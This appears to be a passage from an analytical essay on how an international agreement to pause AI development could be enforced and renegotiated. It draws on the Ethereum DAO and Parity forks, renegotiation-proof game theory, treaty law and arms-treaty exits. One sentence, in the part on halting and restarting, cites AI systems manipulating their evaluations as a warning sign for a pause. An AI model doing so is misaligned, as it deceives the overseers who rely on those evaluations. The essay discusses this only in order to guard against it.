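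Two of these applications went badly wrong, one in 2016 and one in 2017. In both cases the only remedy anyone found was a *hard fork*, a change to the blockchain's software that is incompatible with the old version. Operators who refuse the change end up on a separate chain.

### How somebody drained The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. People bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and token holders would vote on which projects to fund. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). On 17 June, before it had funded anything, somebody began to empty it.

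Token holders could leave by calling a function named "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new "child" fund. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker called this function and then called it again before the first call had finished. The contract paid out before it updated its records, so each repeated call used the old balance. Somebody with a claim to 100 ether could collect 3,000 by calling the function thirty times in a single transaction.

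The attacker took 3,641,694 ether, about a third of the fund. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the flaw a "feature" and said they had "rightfully claimed" the money. Anyone who thought the code was the whole agreement would have found this hard to rebut, because the program had run as written.

The contract also happened to block withdrawals from a new child fund for about 27 days, which gave the developers time to respond. Buterin described a plan for a milder change, a "soft fork", under which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. Miners were the people whose computers added new transactions to the blockchain in return for ether. The soft fork would have frozen the stolen money without moving it. Then researchers found that the soft fork would expose the network to attacks that could overload it, and they urged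 the community to decide sooner on a hard fork, according to Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016).

### How the community decided

Thousands of people had lost money through a mistake that almost nobody had noticed, and the community could return the money through a hard fork. Opponents argued that if people could reverse one valid transaction because they disapproved of it, no transaction was safe. They also asked who was entitled to judge right and wrong for users all over the world.

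The Ethereum Foundation, which paid for much of the software, said that neither it nor any other single entity could make the decision, and that there was no right answer (Wilcke, 2016, *To fork or not to fork*). It would instead set the default in Geth, its version of the software, according to the carbonvote, an online poll in which votes were weighted by how much ether each voter held. Operators who installed the update and changed nothing would follow the poll. Buterin later put turnout at 4.5%, according to Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*. Opponents complained that the organisers had called the poll unofficial until the day before they relied on it.

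Miners voted too, and one vote shows how operators can end up supporting a change they dislike. At Ethpool, a group of miners who combined their computing power, 65% of the vote, weighted by that power, went against supporting the fork. Some members suspected that somebody had rented extra machines to swing the result. The managers supported the fork anyway. They did not want to earn coins on a chain that everybody else would abandon, and the other large pools were supporting the fork.

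Suppose a miner earns 10 on the chain that most people end up using and nothing on the other, and values staying loyal to the old rules at 2. If the fork wins with probability *p*, joining it is worth 10*p* and refusing is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2, so the miner joins whenever *p* is above 0.6. Most miners could therefore prefer the old rules and still carry out the fork, as long as each expected the others to join.

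On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which token holders could claim one ether for every 100 tokens. This was much more than the attacker had taken, because it included ether that friendly hackers had removed from The DAO for safekeeping. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of miners were working on the new chain and that token holders had already received some 4.5 million ether. The software rewrote the balances of a list of accounts without changing any of Ethereum's general rules. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the official record of the fork, called this an "irregular state change".

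### The people who kept the old chain

The update included an option to refuse the fork, and some operators used it. Ethereum Classic (2016) had started five days earlier to keep the original blockchain running for anyone who objected to the rescue. On that chain the transfer never took place, so the attacker's ether stayed where the code had put it. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same number of coins on both chains. The foundation used its own resources to support the new chain.

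The old chain survived, though many people had expected it to die. Exchanges began to trade its coins, and some miners who had never had a stake in The DAO moved their machines to it, according to Ethereum Classic (2025). In August its supporters published a declaration of independence, in which they announced that "code is law" and that nobody was allowed to reverse a transaction for any reason (Ethereum Classic, 2016).

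The same declaration allows changes that fix bugs in the underlying system or upgrade its technology. Somebody has to decide whether a given change is a repair or a reversal, and the operators could drop the principle if enough of them wanted to. The people who ran the old chain kept its rules because they cared more about those rules than about the victims' money. That makes the old chain's commitment firmer than the new chain's, but both still depend on the people who run them.

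### How the Parity wallets froze

Parity Technologies, a British company, wrote wallets for Ethereum that paid out only when several owners had signed. Each wallet was a small smart contract that relied on a shared program, called a library, for most of its instructions. After a theft in July 2017, Parity published a corrected library, but anybody could still register as the library's owner. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed this out in August, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity treated the advice as a suggested enhancement and left it for a later update.

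On 6 November a user called devops199 registered as the library's owner and then ran its kill function, which deleted the library. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote on GitHub, in *anyone can kill your contract*. According to Parity's account, quoted by Sophos, this blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether. The wallets could still accept deposits but could not pay anything out, because the instructions for doing so had been in the library.

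Even if all the owners of a wallet had signed the same request, it would have failed, because each wallet pointed permanently to a library that no longer existed. Their contract had no procedure for joint revision, but it did have a kill function that could end the agreement, and Parity had left control of that function to whoever claimed it first.

### Why EIP-999 failed

Parity first suggested changing how contracts delete themselves throughout Ethereum, but that change turned out to pose serious security risks. In April 2018 its communications manager, Afri Schoedon, published a narrower proposal, *EIP-999*, to restore this one library in a form that nobody could claim or destroy. Its text, quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, emphasised that the proposal would create no new ether and take none from anybody. That made it milder than the DAO fork, which had taken ether from somebody who claimed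 to own it.

Opponents replied that many people had lost ether through mistakes, and that Parity was getting a hearing because it had lost so much. They thought a rescue would reward careless work. Several also feared that a company with a fortune at stake could bribe or mislead whoever made the decision, and that even if Parity was honest, a later applicant might not be.

Schoedon noticed that the critics seemed to want opposite things. An earlier proposal, EIP-867, would have created a standard procedure for recovering lost money, and people objected that recoveries should be rare exceptions. Now they objected that everybody should have the same chance to recover money. Another participant explained that these objections came from different people. Some wanted no recoveries, some would accept only a general procedure, and some would accept only a single exception.

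A division like this can block every change even when most people want one. If 40% of voters reject all recoveries, 30% accept only a procedure and 30% accept only an exception, then 60% want some kind of rescue, but each proposal loses by 70 to 30. Similarly, most parties to an AI treaty might agree that its limit on training runs was wrong but be unable to change it because they disagreed about what should replace it.

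A poll on the proposal drew 639 votes, 330 of them against. When votes were weighted by the ether each voter held, 55% were against and 39.4% in favour, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million*. Brave New Coin reported that critics complained the victims could vote with their frozen ether, but the proposal still lost. The poll was not binding, and Schoedon said he did not endorse it.

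The danger of another split probably mattered more than the poll. One opponent promised in the *EIP-999* discussion to maintain an unforked chain if the proposal went ahead, and Parity said it did not intend to split Ethereum. When Schoedon suggested a change to the proposal in July, a new argument broke out over how developers had reviewed it, according to CoinDesk (2018). The developers never implemented the proposal. Wieczner (2019) reported in *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency* that the money was still frozen in March 2019 and that its owners hoped a different upgrade might release it.

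### Why one rescue worked and the other did not

The two sums were similar in dollar value at the time of each failure, but the DAO fork moved about 23 times as much ether as Parity's wallets held. A far larger share of the people deciding on the DAO fork therefore had money to recover.

The DAO's rescuers also had a deadline. A fork would have become impractical once the attacker could spend the ether, so delaying the decision meant letting the attacker keep the money. The Parity money would stay frozen however long people debated, so opponents of a rescue could win by doing nothing, much as Jefferson had warned about permanent laws. By 2018 people also knew that a disputed fork could split the community for good.

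These explanations fit the facts, but two cases cannot establish which mattered most. It seems clear, though, that the strength of the case for a correction did not decide the outcome. The Parity proposal failed even though it took nothing from anybody, while the DAO fork succeeded despite overriding a claim of ownership. People who expect to fix a bad agreement by changing the software that enforces it cannot assume that the worst mistakes will be the ones that get fixed.

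### How firmly code binds

The code did bind individuals. The attacker could not stop the fork, and Parity could not free its customers' money. One participant in the *EIP-999* discussion noted that people may change their own copy of the blockchain whenever they like, but other computers will detect the change and reject it. Another pointed out that even if every team of developers adopted a change, it would have no effect unless people chose to run it.

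A machine therefore enforces a contract only as firmly as its operators wish. In the running example, a pause held only if a party would lose more than 1 by switching off the device. On Ethereum, the corresponding obstacle was persuading enough operators, which was very hard for one aggrieved company and fairly easy for a large group that wanted its money back. This also weakens the theory that parties can use smart contracts to prevent themselves from renegotiating, because they can still appeal to the operators.

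Ether is worth something only if other people's computers recognise it, so a person who secretly credits himself with a million ether gains nothing. An AI pause would lack this protection, because a state that secretly unlocks its own chips can train a working model without anyone else's approval. Recording the treaty on a shared blockchain would stop one party from rewriting the text, but that party could still break the treaty.

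Both failures also suggest that a contract may need its own procedure for changing it. One of the posts on Hacking Distributed argued for building escape hatches into smart contracts. If the owners of a Parity wallet could have switched to a new library by signing together, nobody would have had to ask all of Ethereum for help, and the quarrel over precedent could have been avoided. A narrow right to revise a contract can thus reduce the need to change the blockchain it runs on. But the kill function showed that such a right has to be limited to the right people.

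### What the cases cannot show about states

Ethereum's developers could write an update and choose its default setting, but operators were free to refuse it, and those who did kept running the old chain without interference. A government, by contrast, can order the engineers who maintain its chips to install new software and imprison them if they refuse. It can also seize a data centre, at home or perhaps abroad. If two governments ran all the machines, little of the restraint that thousands of independent operators placed on each other would remain.

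The dissenters' way out would not work for rival states either. Ethereum could split into two chains and let everyone keep coins on both, but a pause and a race cannot coexist, because if one state leaves the pause, the other loses what it signed for.

The stakes were also tiny compared with those of a war. Operators who overrode a contract to recover some $150 million might do so far more readily to avoid losing one, or they might keep the agreement because they believed that breaking it would be fatal. The two cases don't show which, because the worst anybody faced in either was losing money. Both also come from a single young community within two years. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro said in The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* that other blockchains either had not faced a similar test or had come out of it divided.

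## Why agreements that all parties can reopen lose credibility

Ethereum's users rescued The DAO's investors by jointly overriding a contract, and the parties to a pause could override a punishment in the same way. Requiring mutual consent to change the terms prevents A or B from freeing itself alone. But once A has broken the pause, it will ask B to cancel the punishment, and B will agree if the punishment would hurt B too. If A expects this, the punishment does not deter it.

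B's embargo in the earlier example has this weakness because it would lower each side's payoff by 2. Even if B handed the embargo to an enforcer that B could not stop alone, A and B would both want to stop it together.

### Renegotiation-proofness

Under Selten's test, subgame perfection, a punishment is credible if no single party would want to back out of it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, thought this too lenient for parties who can talk after a breach, because they might all agree to drop the punishment. They proposed a stricter test for agreements that specify what everyone does next, whatever has happened so far. Such an agreement is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it passes Selten's test and no future it prescribes after one course of events is worse for every party than the future it prescribes after another. If one future were worse for everyone,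 the parties could escape it by acting as if the other course of events had taken place. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same idea.

An agreement that passes can still treat a cheat badly, as long as somebody gains from that treatment and so refuses to cancel it.

The test is weak because it compares the futures an agreement prescribes only with one another. A plan to race in every round passes because it prescribes the same future whatever happens, even though both sides would prefer a pause. Farrell and Maskin also defined a strong version, which an agreement fails if, at any stage, both parties would prefer another agreement that passes the weak test.

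### Racing forever after a breach

Suppose A and B play the pause game round after round, and each values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now. This *discount factor* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. A and B agree to pause until one of them races, and then to race forever.

If A keeps the agreement by pausing, it gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − *δ*). If A races, it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Pausing is at least as good for A if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 1/3.

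The threat passes Selten's test, because neither side would want to pause alone while the other raced. But after a breach, both sides would get 3 instead of 1 in every later round if they agreed to overlook it. Farrell and Maskin argued that if the parties believe they can sustain cooperation, they will not give it up because one of them once cheated. A therefore cheats, expecting to get 4 now and 3 in every later round.

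### One round of penance

Van Damme studied a better punishment in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). After a breach, the cheat pauses for a round while the victim races, and then both pause again. If A is the cheat, the payoffs are:

| | Breach | Penance | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 |

If A cheats, it gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second, so it keeps the pause if 3*δ* ≥ 1. A must also be willing to do the penance. If it races instead, it gets 1 rather than 0, but the penance starts again and costs it 3 in the next round. A therefore accepts the penance under the same condition, which again requires a discount factor of at least 1/3.

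B now has a reason to insist on the punishment, because it gets 4 by racing while A does penance and would get only 3 by forgiving A at once. B still has no reason to provoke a breach, because a breach followed by the punishment gives it 4*δ* over the two rounds, less than the 3 + 3*δ* from an unbroken pause.

If both sides race in the same round, the rules have to specify which one must accept the punishment. Farrell and Maskin simply picked the second player, which may not satisfy two governments that each accuse the other of cheating first.

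In general, Farrell and Maskin required a punishment that holds the cheat to less than it gets from the agreement and gives the victim at least as much as the agreement does. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found a faulty step in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions, but one can check the penance above directly. Some rivalries allow such a punishment only if the deal is fairly equal. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it.

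### Why penance may fail in an AI race

A discount factor of 1/3 is easy to meet, since most governments presumably care about next year at least a third as much as this one. The bigger problem is that penance comes after the breach, when the party that cheated may already have won.

Suppose *δ* is 0.9. If a breach gives A a lasting lead, A gets 4 instead of 3 in every round, a gain worth 10 in total. If it does not, A does one round of penance and ends up 1.7 worse off than if it had kept the pause. A therefore gains on average by cheating if the chance of a lasting lead is above about 15%. If *δ* is 0.99, a chance of about 2% is enough. Patience usually helps sustain an agreement, but here it also makes a lasting lead worth more.

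The parties could agree on a longer penance, but A would have to be willing to sit through it while B raced and perhaps gained a lasting lead of its own. With *δ* at 0.9 and no such danger, A would accept at most ten rounds, because beyond that it would do better to keep racing and get 1 a round. If each round carried a 15% chance of leaving A with 0 for good, it would accept at most four. All this also assumes that B can resume racing soon enough after detecting the breach.

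B's racing is also dangerous, which is presumably why B wanted a pause. If B fears losing control of what it builds and so values racing alone at 2 instead of 4, it would rather forgive A and get 3. B's forgiveness does no harm if A has the same fear, because A then doesn't want to cheat. So penance fails when a cautious state faces a reckless one, which is when the cautious state most needs it.

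### Paying a fine or destroying it

A could also buy its way out of the penance. When A pauses and B races, they get 4 between them, but they would get 6 if both paused. If A paid B 1.5 to skip the penance and both paused, B would have 4.5 and A would have 1.5, so both would be better off. The penance then becomes a fine paid to the victim, and its size depends on who bargains better. If A can settle by paying little more than 1, it gains by cheating, because it collects its extra 1 a round before it pays.

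The parties could avoid this haggling by fixing a fine of 2 in advance. Whether the fine survives renegotiation then depends on where the money goes. In the round of the breach, the payoffs would be:

| After A races alone | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collects the fine | 4 | 0 |
| The enforcer destroys the money | 2 | 0 |
| The enforcer pays the money to B | 2 | 2 |

If the enforcer is about to destroy the fine, A can offer B 0.5 to help cancel it. A would then have 3.5 and B would have 0.5, so both gain. Since 3.5 is more than the 3 A would get from pausing, A cheats unless B can negotiate a payment of more than 1. If the fine goes to B instead, B loses whatever A saves by cancelling it, so no deal would benefit both.

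The penalty built into an enforcer affects whether B will agree to lift it. If a lock shuts down A's data centres after a breach, it destroys value, so A can offer B something in return for agreeing to reopen them. If B instead gets to use those data centres for work that the pause allows, B has a reason to refuse.

Paying the fine to the victim gives B a reason to seek a false conviction. B gets 3 while the pause holds, but 5 if it can trick the enforcer into fining an innocent A. Destroying the money would remove that incentive, but the parties would then cancel the fine, so it would not deter a breach. I would still choose to pay the victim if the evidence of a breach were hard to fake.

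### Agreements among many countries

Penance is harder to sustain among more than two parties, because those who punish also give up the benefits of cooperating with each other. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studied treaties that protect shared resources such as the ozone layer. With one set of his numbers, two countries face the same choice as A and B. Each country that pauses loses 4 but adds 3 to every country's payoff, including its own. If every country gets 1 when all race, two countries that both pause get 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 each.

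With a third country, C, a full pause is worth 1 + 9 − 4 = 6 to each country. If A cheats, B and C each get only 1 + 3 = 4 by racing while A does penance, so they would rather forgive A and get 6. Adding the third country therefore makes the pause unsustainable.

A milder penance, in which only B races, works only if C cannot pay B to forgive A. B would get 7 under this penance, more than the 6 from forgiving A, but C would get 3. Together they would have 10 instead of the 12 they would get by forgiving A, so C could pay B enough to forgive A that both would gain. Ali and Liu (2026) have since developed a more general framework for studying when future rewards and punishments deter groups from defecting together.

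Barrett's limit depends on the payoffs. With other payoffs, 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gives up 149 to end up only 1 better off. He concluded that a treaty can keep many countries cooperating only when they have little to gain from it, because the more valuable their cooperation is, the more the punishers lose by suspending it. He had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

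Perfect enforcement would not remove the limit, because states could still refuse to sign. In a second model, Barrett assumed that every country that signs a treaty obeys it, which is what machine enforcement, such as a lock on a chip, is supposed to achieve. With five countries and the payoffs above, two sign and three stay out. Each signatory gets 3, while each outsider gets 7 and would get only 6 by joining.

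The members could threaten to abandon the treaty unless everybody joined, but they would not want to carry out that threat. A machine might carry it out for them, but then a single state that stayed outside would release every member to race. Barrett saw a better method in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restrict trade with non-members. Members of an AI treaty could similarly refuse to sell chips to outsiders. They would lose some sales but would not have to race.

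His models treat all countries as identical, but very few states can now compete at the frontier of AI. If only the United States and China could realistically race, the more hopeful two-country result would apply, at least until a third state caught up.

### Secretly rewritten instructions

B knows about any renegotiation that needs its consent, but A can also renegotiate with its own agents in secret. Suppose A hires a company to run its data centres and shows B the contract, under which the company forfeits its fee if it allows a forbidden training run. A could then sign a second contract that pays the company more than that fee for allowing one.

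Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract outsiders cannot observe does not work as a commitment when everybody knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do its job, and that the agent and its employer have the same preferences over income and effort. B should then expect the company to behave just as A would.

These conditions typically fail. Katz found that when they do, terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk with it can also commit the agent. For example, a ministry might pay its chip inspectors a fixed salary because they dislike risk. The inspectors would then gain nothing from helping a secret project succeed, and B could trust the arrangement because the ministry had its own reasons for it.

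AI agents may be closer to the case in which secret contracts do not commit anybody. An agent with exactly the same goals as its government has no separate interests that a contract could use to influence it. Secretly retraining the agent has much the same effect as a second contract. Only instructions that nobody can change would avoid this problem. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* follows Schelling in describing an agent bound by such instructions as a commitment device.

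### Contracts that bar renegotiation

If the parties' power to consent weakens a punishment, they could try to give up that power. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) proposes smart contracts as a way to do this. The paper addresses *hold-up*, in which one party spends money on a deal and the other then demands better terms.

Holden and Malani's main example is a court case from the early 1900s. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents a salmon. Once the company had taken them to Alaska, they refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. One court upheld the new terms, but a higher court rejected them. The fishermen may have been exploiting the company's position, or they may have reasonably believed that its nets were inadequate. Holden and Malani argued that courts often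 cannot tell these two kinds of case apart. An AI treaty would raise the same difficulty whenever a party asked for new terms and said that circumstances had changed.

The parties could write a large fine into the contract for anyone who reopens it, but they often have an incentive to cancel the fine once it falls due. Holden and Malani imagined a machine that holds a party's cash and burns it if the party breaks its word, or if anyone, even a court, tries to switch the machine off. In their more practical version, a smart contract sends the fine to randomly generated blockchain addresses and publishes the keys, so that any stranger can take the money. If a court ordered the other party to refund the fine, the contract could increase the fine by the same amount. The contract could also monitor both parties' accounts and messages to detect attempts to undo its terms through a second deal.

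In the pause example, this could make it practical to destroy the fine after all. If the money disappears as soon as the enforcer detects a breach, A has no time to make B an offer. An embargo, by contrast, lasts for months or years, and governments can lift it at any time. But instant enforcement also leaves no time to discover that the enforcer has made a mistake. Holden and Malani acknowledged a similar problem with emails, since someone who accidentally sent a draft offer could not take it back.

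Holden and Malani admitted several other limits. The contract cannot detect what employees say to each other in person, a party may not own enough to pay the fine, and governments might ban such contracts. They thought a ban unlikely because blockchains have other uses, but that is less reassuring for a treaty, whose parties are governments and can change their own laws. They also argued that a court could not reverse the payment without controlling most of the network's computing power or tokens, yet The DAO's rescuers persuaded most miners to support them. Malani was an adviser to a blockchain company, and both men were consultants to a start-up in the field when they wrote the paper. They stated that neither connection had any bearing on their argument.

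The most serious drawback of locking the terms is that the parties lose the power to correct honest mistakes. Holden and Malani advised locking the original terms only if the expected harm from hold-up exceeds the expected harm from inflexibility. When the parties know enough about each other's costs and benefits, Holden and Malani preferred to use fines to protect a renegotiation procedure in which one party has the right to insist on a default trade and the other can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

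The parties to a pause could lock only part of their agreement, so that nobody could change or cancel fines for past breaches but both governments could still change the limit on future training runs. A could then ask B for a higher limit, but could not exceed the old one first and then negotiate to have the fine cancelled.

### A laboratory test

Economists have also tested whether people cancel punishments that hurt everybody. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), 346 students played up to 20 rounds of a two-stage pricing game, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. In the first stage, two players who both chose a high price got 60 points each. If one chose a medium price instead, that player got 114 and the other lost 24. In the second stage, each got 120 if both chose high prices, 90 if both chose medium prices and 30 if both chose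 low ones.

The threat of low prices in the second stage could deter cheating, since a player would earn 60 + 120 by cooperating but only 114 + 30 by cheating and being punished. But after somebody had cheated, both players would do better by choosing high prices and getting 120 each. The theory therefore predicted that players who could talk between the stages would forgive each other, and that cooperation in the first stage would collapse.

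Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4% of players chose the high price in the first stage. From the eleventh round, 64 students could chat only before the first stage, and another 76 could chat before each stage. The rest could send only preset messages or none. Cooperation among those who could chat only before the first stage fell for several rounds, then recovered to 72% in the last round. Cooperation among those who could also chat between stages was higher overall and never declined, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted.

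As the theory predicted, victims were more forgiving when they could talk between the stages. After the other player broke an agreement to choose high prices, 65% of victims who could talk chose the high price in the second stage, compared with 45% of those who could not. This made cheating profitable on average, but most players still did not cheat. Cooper and Kühn thought this was because victims could tell the cheats off, which 73% of them did.

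That explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. The 56 players who were never told off broke only 2% of their agreements, but only players who cheated could be told off, so this figure partly reflects how Cooper and Kühn sorted them. A follow-up experiment is more persuasive. Its players could renegotiate only through fixed messages, so they could not insult each other, and renegotiation then made little difference to cooperation.

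The other 20 players broke 49% of their agreements, and 52% after somebody had told them off. In a pause between two states, one government that behaved like these players would be enough to restart the race. Cooper and Kühn also warned that people who decide on behalf of a company may care less about reproaches from outsiders, because they feel responsible to their colleagues, and the same could be true of officials. The stakes in the experiment were also tiny. A player gained about 40 cents by undercutting a trusting partner, and the prospect of an angry message can easily outweigh that, whereas a government that kept its word might be giving up a permanent lead in AI.

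## Who may change or leave an agreement to halt an AI race

The parties to a pause could require unanimous consent to change it. They could instead let any party leave on its own, let any party halt AI development but require all of them to agree before it restarts, or give the decision to a separate body. The choice matters more under machine enforcement than in an ordinary treaty, because a government that dislikes the terms cannot simply stop complying.

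### Leaving alone after giving notice

Suppose either side may leave the pause on its own after a *notice period*, the time between announcing withdrawal and no longer being bound by the terms. If A gives notice and B is ready to race by the day the terms end, both race and each gets 1. A would have got 3 by staying, so it has very little reason to leave.

A can still win the prize of 4 if B isn't ready. Suppose B needs nine months to reassemble its teams and prepare its data centres, while A prepared before giving notice. With twelve months' notice, both can start racing at the same time. With four, A races alone for five months, which might be enough for a lasting lead. Hidden preparation can defeat even a long notice period. If A has secretly built so much that B would need eighteen months to match it, A still races alone for six months after twelve months' notice.

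Let *p* be the chance that leaving gives A a decisive lead, so that A gets 4 and B gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1. Leaving is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A. If A values the pause at 3, it gains by leaving only if *p* is above two-thirds. But if an election brings in a government that values the pause at 2, A will leave once *p* is above one-third. B therefore needs both a long notice period and inspections that would reveal A's preparations.

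With enough notice, a side that only wants to win gains nothing by leaving, while a side that has come to think the pause is worse than a race can still leave. But the rule also gives power to whichever party would lose least if the pause collapsed. If A now values the pause at 0.9, it actually prefers to leave, so it can demand almost 2 from B without a machine to make the threat believable.

One party's notice to leave should also release the others on the day it releases that party. Otherwise B would have to give notice too, and each week it spent deciding whether A was bluffing would give A another week to race alone. In an agreement with many members, though, this rule would let a small country with no AI industry restart the race between the two largest members. The members could avoid that by releasing everyone only when the departing state is able to race.

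### Changing anything only together

If every change needs everyone's consent, A cannot lawfully free itself alone, so B only has to worry about cheating. But this rule also lets whichever party prefers the existing terms block any change, and that party may demand payment for correcting a mistake that hurts only its rival.

A rule that requires every party's consent can block good changes even when all parties act in good faith. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting a good change, two parties will both accept it 81% of the time, but fifteen will all accept it only about 21% of the time. A party that can neither correct the terms nor leave has more reason to look for a way around the locks. Requiring joint consent also does little to protect the punishments, since the parties may agree to cancel them once they fall due.

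### Stopping alone and restarting together

A rule that lets any party halt development but requires everyone's consent to restart it makes sense if a wrongful restart would be much worse than a wrongful halt. Suppose two governments judge independently whether it is safe to restart, and each is wrong one time in ten. Requiring both to agree, rather than letting one decide, lowers the share of dangerous restarts approved from 10% to 1%, but raises the share of safe restarts blocked from 10% to 19%.

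This rule gives more power to the most cautious party. It also gives more power to a party that is behind, because that party can freeze its rival's work while it catches up in areas the agreement leaves free. A cannot end a halt that B imposed out of spite. If A expects such halts, it may hide some chips from the system, and B would then have good reason to distrust it.

The parties could reduce this danger by requiring evidence for a halt. Wagman (2026) suggested in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified work. Examples include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI systems do on their own, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by those systems to manipulate their evaluations. A halt could also lapse after a month unless the other parties confirmed it.

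### Leaving the decision to a separate body

An outside body could correct a mistake that hurts only one rival without asking the other's permission, and it would not be competing in the race, so it could not win by lifting the pause. But this would give power to the body's members and to whoever appoints and pays them. Each rival would trust the pause only as far as it trusted those people, and might defy a decision that it considered biased.

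If a council can change the agreement by vote, its voting rule can make it unacceptable to the states whose participation matters most. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and ten other countries would be elected to two-year terms. Ten members make a quorum and most decisions need a simple majority, so six votes could approve a new limit on training runs over the objections of both the United States and China. Either country seems unlikely to let such votes control its chips. Both would more readily accept a body that could only propose changes, but that body could not break a deadlock between them.

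### What treaty law assumes

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, the presumption under Article 56 is that no party may leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice. The presumption would give a treaty-following AI agent legal grounds for holding its government to a pause that had no exit clause.

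Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the most likely ground for leaving an AI agreement is that a state outside it has gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But anyone who negotiates a pause will have thought about outsiders and about rapid progress in AI, so the members may struggle to claim that they did not foresee either. Parties that want the right to leave in either case should write it into the agreement.

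The default rules are also slow when one side cheats. Article 60 lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. Under Article 65 it must first notify the other side and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. A breakout would surely count as urgent, but if the enforcer had to wait for lawyers to agree that it did, B's chips would stay locked while A raced. The agreement should therefore specify how soon after a breach by one side the other is no longer bound.

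### How states have used their exits

Four arms treaties show how governments have behaved under different exit clauses. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

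| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before 31 December 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everybody two years later |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, took it back, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 |
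| New START (2010) | Three months | Nobody left, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

Japan's rivals had plenty of warning that it would leave the treaty. Time reported that the whole world had long expected it, and the notice period gave everyone two more years to prepare. The notice period did not ensure compliance, since several parties had already broken the treaty in spirit or outright, according to Finke. Any party could also call a conference if it felt that changed circumstances threatened its naval security, and the treaty required another conference after eight years to consider new technology. Neither conference could change the terms unless every party agreed.

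The ABM Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol, 2002) explained that a party could leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT and New START contain similar clauses, and each state decides for itself whether such events have occurred. President George W. Bush's reason for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty was that it hindered the development of defences against future attacks by terrorists or rogue states. An enforcer could easily apply such a clause, because it would only have to authenticate the notice and check that the notice period had passed. The departing state would also have to give its reasons, but this requirement would not restrain it.

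In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the American exit a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. He said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences. In the running example, the United States could not win a 4 by leaving because Russia could already counter its defences, but a state that had stopped developing AI might be unable to counter a rival that left the agreement.

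North Korea cancelled its first notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it took effect, which Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows. This rule lets a government change its mind, but also lets it announce an exit, collect concessions and stay. Many states do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal as valid, but the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not stop its programme.

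Russia stopped taking part in New START without leaving it. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that President Vladimir Putin attributed the decision to Western military support for Ukraine. To withdraw, Russia would have had to cite events related to the treaty's subject and give three months' notice, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*.

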